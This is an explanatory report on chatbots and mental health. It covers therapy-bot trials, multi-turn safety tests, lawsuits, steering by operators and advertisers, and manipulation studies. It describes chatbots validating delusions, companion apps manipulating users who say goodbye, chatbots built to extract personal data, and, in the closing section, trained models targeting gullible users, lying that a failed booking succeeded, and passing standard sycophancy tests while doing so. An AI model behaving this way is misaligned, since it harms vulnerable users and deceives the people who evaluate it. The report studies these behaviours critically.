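Woebot, an early mental-health chatbot, taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice unhelpful thoughts and test them against the facts. Wysa combined supportive conversation with structured exercises. Older programs often choose from replies that people wrote in advance, while newer ones generate their replies with a language model. Prewritten replies can be clumsy, but a program limited to them cannot make up new details that add to a user's delusion.

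### What trials of therapy programs have found

Therabot is the best-known program of the newer kind. Its developers fine-tuned a language model, training it further on examples chosen by experts. In a 2025 trial, researchers at Dartmouth College assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by over 0.8 standard deviations more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group. According to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, the trial demonstrated that a conversational program can deliver psychological treatment under controlled conditions. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it get neither attention nor the hope that comes with starting treatment.

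The improvement looks just as large in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, a pilot by Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the program's maker, Slingshot AI. Among 299 US adults with at least moderate symptoms, depression fell by 0.93 SD and anxiety by 0.79 SD within ten weeks. But the pilot had no comparison group, and many participants would have improved anyway, because people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst. The researchers also classed 57.2% of participants as not responding, and the average was high because the rest improved a great deal.

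Pooled controlled trials show a more modest benefit. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 SD compared with control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the control group. Results varied considerably across studies. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants showed practically no effect (0.03 SD).

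*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. Loneliness fell over the semester both among students who had the app and among those who did not, presumably because they were making friends, but it fell faster among those with the app. Without the comparison group, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the app. The analysis included everyone who was given the app, however little they used it, so the results do not reflect only enthusiastic users.

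### How much of this applies to general chatbots

Trials of therapy programs show that software can guide someone through a useful exercise, and a general chatbot can describe the same exercises. But the people in those trials had agreed to treatment, and researchers watched for problems. ChatGPT's users get no such screening and may stop after one reply. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes that people use even purpose-built, self-directed mental-health programs far less in everyday life than in trials.

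Direct evidence on general-purpose models is less encouraging. In the AI Security Institute's trial of GPT-4o, people who discussed a personal problem with the model were no better off weeks later than people who chatted with it about hobbies. Most participants were not ill and each had only one conversation, so the trial does not rule out a benefit from repeated use by people who are depressed.

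Trials that could settle the matter are still small. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This is the right comparison, but they describe the study as a pilot, and with about 60 people in each group it could easily miss a moderate difference between the two chatbots. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports an even smaller pilot, in which Afghan women talked for an hour with GPT-4 or a "supportive listener" chatbot, or went on a waiting list. Only about 20 women used each chatbot, and the researchers followed them for a week.

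A chatbot's knowledge cannot replace such trials either. The clearest evidence comes from general medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and asked them to deal with it as though it had happened at home. Some participants used a chatbot built on a model from OpenAI, Meta or Cohere, and the rest used any source they liked.

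| | Models tested alone | People using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action, such as going to hospital | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the comparison group. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes three problems: participants often didn't know which details to mention, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and good suggestions came mixed with bad ones. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with web searches or their own judgement, which goes somewhat further than a finding of no difference. The models were older than today's, and newer ones may ask better questions.

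Missing details may be a bigger problem in mental health. A patient with a headache can at least report when it started. Someone in a manic episode, a period of extreme energy and confidence, may describe a week without sleep as the best week of their life. A model could pass exams on mania and still take that description at face value.

### Loneliness and reliance over weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of longer use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

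By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because everyone in the trial used it, and the holidays or the season may have affected them all. A comparison group with a different daily task would have helped separate these influences. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had such a group, and compared people who chatted on Replika with people who played word games.

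More alarmingly, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers controlled for participants' initial loneliness and socialising. These heavier users also scored higher on compulsive use and on emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

But the heavy users chose how much to talk. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, close to the minimum, while a few talked for much longer, in one case nearly 28 minutes. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might both talk more and feel lonelier. The result is equally consistent with heavy use isolating people and with isolated people becoming heavy users, and both could be true of the same person.

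The comparisons between assigned groups gave smaller and more mixed results. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, but this advantage faded with longer use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who could talk about anything. None of these differences exceeded 0.11 points on scales of four or five points. The differences are also not purely the result of random assignment, because the voices led people to talk for longer and Fang and colleagues had to adjust for that.

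Later trials fill some of this trial's gaps. The three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included people who used no chatbot, and users of the agreeable chatbot did not spend less time with other people. In DeepMind's trial, participants grew closer to the chatbot within days. A few weeks of use therefore seems to cause slight attachment and little social withdrawal in most people. Trials of typical adults can't rule out a much stronger effect on a few, and the worst reported cases involve months of use.

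### How a long conversation can strengthen a false belief

Suppose the man who dreads his email finds that colleagues have stopped copying him into messages. He tells a chatbot that they are planning to get rid of him. The chatbot replies that his worry makes sense and that a sudden change can mean something. When he asks what it might mean, the chatbot lists some possibilities, including that his manager has told people to leave him out, and offers to arrange the emails in a timeline.

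The timeline is now part of the text that the model continues, so when he asks the next evening what his manager is planning, the most likely reply assumes there is a plan. A colleague's friendly remark goes into the timeline as an attempt to keep him off guard. If the product has a memory, a note that he is "being pushed out at work" may carry the belief into new chats that contain none of his original doubts.

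Meanwhile he has stopped having lunch with the woman at the next desk, who could have told him the team had switched to a new mailing list. He trusts the chatbot more than her because he thinks it has the whole story, though it is working only from his messages and its own earlier replies.

The mistake has a simple mathematical form. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, a person who hears the chatbot agree should update like this:

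new odds = old odds × P(chatbot agrees, if the belief is true) / P(chatbot agrees, if it is false)

Suppose a user gives a suspected plot a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9, and doubles those odds each time the chatbot agrees with him. After five such replies, his odds are 32 to 9, or 78%. But if the chatbot would agree with a true belief 90% of the time and a false one 85% of the time, each reply should multiply his odds by only about 1.06, and five should bring him to 13%. Even that is too high, because the later replies mostly repeat the earlier ones.

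Weilnhammer and colleagues call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which replies that would help most people reinforce the particular problem of the person who gets them. Agreement can strengthen a suspicion in someone prone to psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality. Reassurance can similarly harm someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who feels better for a few minutes and then needs to ask again.

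### Testing for risk turn by turn

Many safety tests send a chatbot one worrying message and grade the reply, so they would miss most of what happened to the man with the timeline. To test whole conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, in which one language model plays a vulnerable user, a second is the chatbot being tested, and a third grades the chatbot's behaviour. The team came from University College London, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

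The researchers gave each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, becoming dependent on the chatbot or getting help with something risky. The researchers ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. They graded each reply on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

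Concerning replies became more common as conversations went on, especially with simulated users who had mania or psychosis, and when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or glorify their condition. Simulated users with OCD received the fewest concerning replies. Those without a vulnerability got safer replies even when they had the same aims, so the concerning replies came partly from how the chatbots responded to signs of illness.

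The chatbots differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Except for Grok, newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company. Because Claude models had also played the users and graded the replies, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

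The researchers also took the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. In the invented case, the chatbot might instead say that a week without sleep makes most things look threatening, and suggest asking the colleague about the emails. For at least five more exchanges, the chatbots' replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average, a small improvement on a ten-point scale but one that came from changing a single message. Changing the user's message just before the bad reply also made that reply much safer, but developers can't control what users write.

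The model playing the user was set up to provoke a failure and could stop once it got one, which would by itself produce some rise in risk over the conversation. The University of Oxford therefore warns against treating the results as estimates of how often such replies occur in ordinary use. The tests also used developer access, without the public products' filters, memory and system prompts.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Clinicians who read excerpts mostly found them plausible, and their ratings of the replies agreed with the grading model's about as well as with one another's, though neither agreement was strong. But Bean and colleagues had found that simulated patients could not predict where real people's conversations with a chatbot would fail. SIM-VAIL is therefore better for finding weaknesses and comparing models than for predicting what will happen to patients.

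### What reports of delusions can show

Researchers studying real cases have mostly had to rely on people who come forward. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected accounts of harm through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. Clinicians and researchers led from King's College London analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*).

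More than half of those 102 involved grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, and nearly half involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 reports, 57% described isolation, a third described a relationship breakdown and 21% described a hospital admission. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. Two-thirds of the reports concerned ChatGPT, which may only reflect how many people use it.

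Chatbots had validated the person's beliefs in 59 reports (31.9%) and challenged them in three (1.6%). These figures count only what people chose to mention on a form about harm, so they do not show how often chatbots agree with delusions or question them. Someone describing how a chatbot encouraged her brother's delusion has little reason to mention the times it told him to see a doctor, and may never have seen those replies. Morrin and colleagues caution that something missing from a report may still have happened. The raters also agreed only moderately on whether a report described a delusion.

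Researchers can't calculate a rate from reports like these, because they would need to know how many people in a defined group used chatbots and how many of those users developed delusions. The 185 leave out people who recovered quickly, never linked their illness to a chatbot or had not heard of the project, as well as the hundreds of millions who came to no harm.

The reports also cannot show what caused the illness. A person entering a manic episode sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available all night, so long chats may be an early symptom of the episode and may also make it worse. Of the people who reported on themselves, 55% already had a psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8% had been diagnosed with psychosis. To separate cause from symptom, researchers would have to follow a large group of users, starting before any of them fell ill.

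Where people gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. This timing may be linked to two changes OpenAI made that April, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT a memory across chats. But OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and the timing could also reflect growing overall use and a form that opened in August 2025, which would attract recent cases.

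The reports provide evidence that the loop happens outside simulations, with serious consequences, and give some idea of where to look for it. People had typically used a chatbot for a year, most commonly for companionship. A test that lasts ten exchanges may be too short to reproduce those conditions.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI can look for warning signs across its whole user base, and in October 2025 it published estimates of how common they are. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gives the share of users who show each sign in a given week. The last column multiplies these shares by the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), assuming the shares had not changed.

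| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that 0.05% of messages show suicidal intent and 0.01% show signs of psychosis or mania. These shares are lower than the shares of users, since even people in crisis write about other things.

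Estimates of anything this rare depend heavily on the accuracy of the method. If 0.10% of users expressed suicidal intent, and the method found them all but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, the estimate would be 0.15%, which is 50% too high. Missed cases would lower the estimate. The figures also measure only how many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, not how many are in crisis because of it. The cause matters less for designing safeguards, because more than a million people a week may need a good answer either way.

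### Safeguards for users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional help. OpenAI estimates that this cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the share of replies that followed the company's rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide.

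When experts judged the replies, the gain was smaller but still substantial, with 39% to 52% fewer unsatisfactory answers than GPT-4o gave. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests around cases that its models were handling badly. The low starting score for psychosis therefore does not mean that ChatGPT used to fail three in four psychotic users, and the later scores do not give the failure rate in ordinary use. None of these tests followed users to see whether they got help or felt better, a gap that Bean and colleagues exposed in medicine.

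Long conversations are harder to make safe. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says it is strengthening its safeguards so they stay reliable in long conversations, and working on a model that responds properly when someone mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another. It also acknowledges that its blocking software has let harmful content through because the software rated it as less serious than it was.

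Other safeguards involve people outside the conversation. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in February 2026 it announced a feature that would let adult users name a trusted contact. The trusted-contact feature addresses the last stage of the loop, in which nobody outside the chat is left to correct the user. It depends on the user having someone to name and naming them while well.

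Developers could also check each reply before the user sees it, as the AI Security Institute did in its advice trial. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest software that edits the reply at the first signs of escalation. They also warn that fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, a warmer chatbot may be less likely to go along with a dangerous plan but more likely to leave a lonely user talking to no one else.

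### What the lawsuits allege

Several families say such safeguards came too late or did not work. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, brought the first case of its kind against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and systematically isolated him from the people close to him.

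OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still make a person feel, through other replies, that nobody else understands him, which a count of referrals would not show.

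By May 2026, a San Francisco court was coordinating twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or worsened users' mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the number was 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest plaintiffs, the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical discussions and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when the boy spoke of suicide. Two other plaintiffs allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say they are recovering.

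A central question in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Makers of a defective product can be liable even if they took reasonable care, so OpenAI argues that it provides a service. The families argue that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025, in a case over the death of a 14-year-old, a federal judge in Florida accepted that the Character.AI app could count as a product. The ruling let most of the claims go ahead without deciding whether they were true, and it does not bind California courts.

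Other cases are at a similarly early stage. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a federal judge's procedural decision not to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. In North Carolina, a couple accuse Google of giving their 13-year-old daughter access to a dangerous version of Gemini on a school laptop, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

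State governments have also sued OpenAI, using a different argument. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. This may be easier to prove than a claim that a chatbot caused a particular death, because the states can compare OpenAI's public statements with what it knew.

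The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase their use and make them dependent. Because this alleges intent and not only carelessness, the states can't prove it from chat logs alone. They would need evidence from inside the company, such as what its staff measured, what they knew about dependent users and which goals they set for the model.

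## Who can steer a chatbot's advice, and what they gain from it

A transcript seldom shows why a chatbot wrote what it did. When a woman asks whether to leave her silent boyfriend, at least six things besides her question may have shaped the reply she sees or what appears beside it.

| Point of control | What goes in | What could come out | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text the developer collects, including text that outsiders published | A lean towards views or names common in that text | Auditors ask several models the same question with web search off |
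| Post-training | The developer's sample answers, ratings and written principles | A habit, such as flattery or caution | Auditors compare replies to many invented users, before and after an update |
| System prompt | The operator's hidden instructions | A favoured topic, product or answer | The topic crops up where it doesn't belong, or the same model answers differently elsewhere |
| Web sources | Pages the chatbot finds in a search | A summary that follows whoever published most | The user opens the links and checks who wrote them |
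| Memory | Notes from earlier chats | Advice based on an old or mistaken note | The user reads the notes, or asks again with memory off |
| Advertising | Advertisers' bids and text, and signals from the chat | A labelled ad or, if the separation failed, a sponsored answer | The label reveals the ad, but only a comparison with ad-free accounts might reveal the sponsored answer |

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, traces a chatbot's character to a series of choices, from the training text to what appears on the screen. Developers and operators control most of these choices directly. Developers can make some of them public by publishing the values they train a model to follow.

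The system prompt is the quickest to change. Retraining a model takes time and money, but an operator can rewrite a paragraph of instructions in a minute and affect every conversation that starts afterwards. But the effect may fade in a long chat. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which models drifted significantly from their assigned persona within about eight turns.

Outsiders can usually detect steering only by comparing replies. In one study that the review describes, Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Anyone who spoke both languages could have found the difference but could not have told from the replies whether someone at Google had ordered it.

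### The Grok episode

Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about other subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. If so, one person with access could, without the company's agreement, change what Grok told its users.

People noticed because the subject had nothing to do with their questions. A subtler instruction would be much harder to spot. For example, an operator could tell a chatbot to answer questions about an election by starting with one candidate's achievements and her rival's scandals. Every sentence could be true and relevant, so a voter would have no reason to suspect anything.

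Software can also help hide the steering. In their experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues had a second model check whether each argument fitted naturally into the conversation. If an argument in a reply's last paragraph seemed forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. Any operator could copy this method, though the experiment doesn't show that any have.

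### Outsiders who write for chatbots

Political campaigns can try to influence a chatbot's answers by publishing pages for it to find, though they can't edit its system prompt. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that campaigns were publishing material to change what chatbots say about candidates. This should work best in contests with little press coverage, where a candidate's own website may make up much of the search results.

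Writing a clear web page is ordinary campaigning, and it need not mislead anyone who can see whose page it is. But a chatbot can mislead people by repeating the page's claims as though they were a neutral summary.

In the Japanese election audit, several models relied heavily on the Communist Party's site, which suggests that open web pages can strongly affect chatbots' answers even if nobody wrote them for chatbots. To show that a campaign had deliberately changed a chatbot's answers, researchers would have to ask the same questions before and after the campaign published its pages, and rule out other changes to the model in between.

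Outsiders might also try to plant text in a model's training data, or trick a chatbot into saving a false note in its memory. A chatbot could save a false note by mistake, too. If the woman spends a weekend at her sister's and the chatbot records that she has moved out, it may later advise her as if the relationship were over.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

Advertisers are the newest outsiders with an interest in these conversations. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries.

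ChatGPT had just over a billion weekly users in August, so $1 billion a year from ads comes to slightly less than a dollar per user, while a US subscriber to ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, pays $96 a year. OpenAI therefore has a good deal to gain by making its ads more effective.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that adults on the free and Go plans may see a labelled ad below a reply, or while ChatGPT generates an image. People on more expensive plans see none, and free users can turn ads off if they accept lower usage limits. The system chooses ads using the current conversation, the advertiser's targeting choices and bid, and the ad's predicted performance. If the user leaves personalisation on, it may also use past chats and memory.

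OpenAI says that the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, can affect which ad appears, but promises that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the replies. It says that the ads run on separate systems, that by default ChatGPT has no access to the ad on the user's screen, and that the company does not share users' chats with advertisers.

Ads are not supposed to appear near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics". This should cover questions about voting or chest tightness. The list does not mention relationships, though it may be incomplete. A woman who asks about her boyfriend could conceivably see a dating app ad just below a reply suggesting that she leave him. Even if the ad did not influence the reply, it might make leaving seem more attractive.

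The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published shortly before the launch, calls these commitments vague and easy to reinterpret. It also points to the financial pressure on OpenAI, which expected to burn through $115 billion over five years.

The advertising has expanded since then, but the stated principles have not changed. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) described ads at the bottom of answers. By October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced image ads and better tools for measuring ads' impact. Neither change breaks a promise, but users could not easily tell if OpenAI broke its promise of independent answers. Researchers could test whether the answers are independent by repeatedly asking free and ad-free accounts the same questions and checking whether advertisers'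 products came up more often in the free ones.

Google has already tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and now seems to be preparing them for Gemini. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes a vacancy at Google DeepMind for an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app. The ads would be based on what several messages suggest someone might buy. Google later made the job title less explicit but left the description unchanged. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) links the plan to slowing growth in Google's advertising business.

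Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out ads beside Claude's replies and sponsored content within them. It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. A chatbot without ads would consider causes such as stress, surroundings and habits, while an ad-funded one would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept clearly separate from the replies reward a company for keeping people chatting, although the most useful conversation may be a short one.

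This is a reasonable argument, but it also suits a company that earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. Anthropic has not ruled out changing the policy, and promises to explain why if it does. Subscriptions also tempt companies to encourage dependence, because customers who feel they can't manage without a chatbot are unlikely to cancel. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

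### What a hidden aim does to a conversation

OpenAI says its design keeps sponsors out of the answers. Researchers have given chatbots hidden aims to find out what could happen if someone's interests did influence the answers.

Shen and colleagues asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four versions had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as making users dependent, extracting their data or getting them to spend money, and the other two had a benign counterpart. Some versions also used a profile of the participant's personality, values and circumstances.

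Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. For the commercial aim, one statement was that paid mental-health tools generally work better than free practices. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts changes in both directions and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it doesn't show how far the manipulation moved anyone. The main results also combine the commercial aim with the other four, so they are limited evidence of how well a sponsored recommendation would work. The researchers measured beliefs straight after the chat and avoided high-stakes questions, so it's unclear whether the changes lasted or whether people would be more careful with a serious decision.

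Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which people who talked to a chatbot with a hidden aim shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. The chatbot was nearly as effective with the hidden aim alone as when it also used explicit psychological tactics. Reviewers who look only for tactics such as guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss a good deal of effective steering.

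The newer experiment supports the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues ran several existing tests for manipulative or deceptive language on all the conversations, and found almost no relation between the scores and how much people's beliefs changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14, where 1 is perfect). The tests may still be good at finding tactics, as the researchers stress, but they don't show whether a tactic worked.

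The researchers also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. But its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, only slightly better than the 15.7-point average error from always predicting no change.

### Chatbots designed to draw out personal information

Personal information is valuable to advertisers and scammers, and it can make later steering more precise. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes an experiment in which 502 people tried chatbots and learned its purpose only afterwards. Some of the chatbots had instructions to extract personal details in one of three ways: asking directly, appealing to benefits for the user, or "reciprocal" conversation.

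The malicious chatbots got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. The reciprocal strategy worked best, and users showed little awareness of the privacy risk. In this strategy, the chatbot offered sympathy, told stories about other people's experiences, accepted the user's feelings without judgement and promised confidentiality. A kind listener does much the same, so users would not have been able to tell from the chatbot's manner that it was malicious.

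The researchers built these chatbots from freely available models, including Mistral and two versions of Llama, and say that this takes little programming skill. A scammer could therefore offer a free "relationship coach" and collect what people tell it. The experiment shows that such a product could work, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has instructions of this kind.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

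Emotional pressure already appears in commercial companion apps. Many of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or ads, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave.

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it as they would another app. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in the longest conversations. So the most engaged users give an app the most chances to keep them from leaving.

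The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. They classified the replies by hand. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and the well-being app Flourish in none. The paper's headline rate of 37% is the average without Flourish, and including it would lower the rate to 31%.

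To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a goodbye message, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Says a polite goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
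| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people who got a polite goodbye wrote hardly anything more. Even the most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer on average. The extra time could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night, but the experiment tested only one farewell.

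When the chatbot hinted at one more thing, people stayed out of curiosity. All the tactics also drew angry replies, which counted as further engagement. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt did not explain it either, perhaps because participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. In a sample of those who wrote back, 43% were polite to the chatbot and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

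Manipulative farewells can also lose a company customers. In a final experiment, they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Companies therefore have a reason to drop needy and coercive farewells, but less reason to drop the hint, which kept people longest and drew few complaints.

The audit cannot show whether the companies intended this behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics are part of the apps' default behaviour, because they appeared after only four messages. But several of the apps let users choose among characters, and a model playing a possessive boyfriend may be copying how such characters cling in fiction. If carelessness is enough to count as manipulation, that explanation does little to excuse the companies, because they could have tested how their products respond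 when someone says goodbye, and Flourish's results show that the tactics are avoidable.

These rates do not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because De Freitas and colleagues deliberately studied apps that sell an emotional relationship, not general assistants. Someone using an assistant for a task such as a spreadsheet is less likely to say goodbye or to feel rude for leaving. But people also use general chatbots for company, and the companion in the experiment was a general model with special instructions. An operator could produce the same behaviour with a system prompt, so the difference between the two kinds of product depends partly on the operator's instructions.

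### Training that finds the easiest users to please

Steering can also arise without anyone asking for it. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). After each round of conversations, training made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

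The researchers first assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, a model that was almost entirely well-behaved at first was encouraging drug use in therapy-like conversations. Another learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and rewarded the good news.

In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% but gave the rest appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

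Suppose 1,000 people talk to the chatbot, 20 of whom want encouragement to drink while the other 980 want honest advice. Honest advice for everyone gets 980 thumbs-up, and encouragement for everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get all 1,000 by giving each group what it wants. Training rewards the model for doing this even if the developer has never thought about vulnerable users.

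Such behaviour is easy to miss. A developer who read 100 of these conversations at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%.

Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it worse. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

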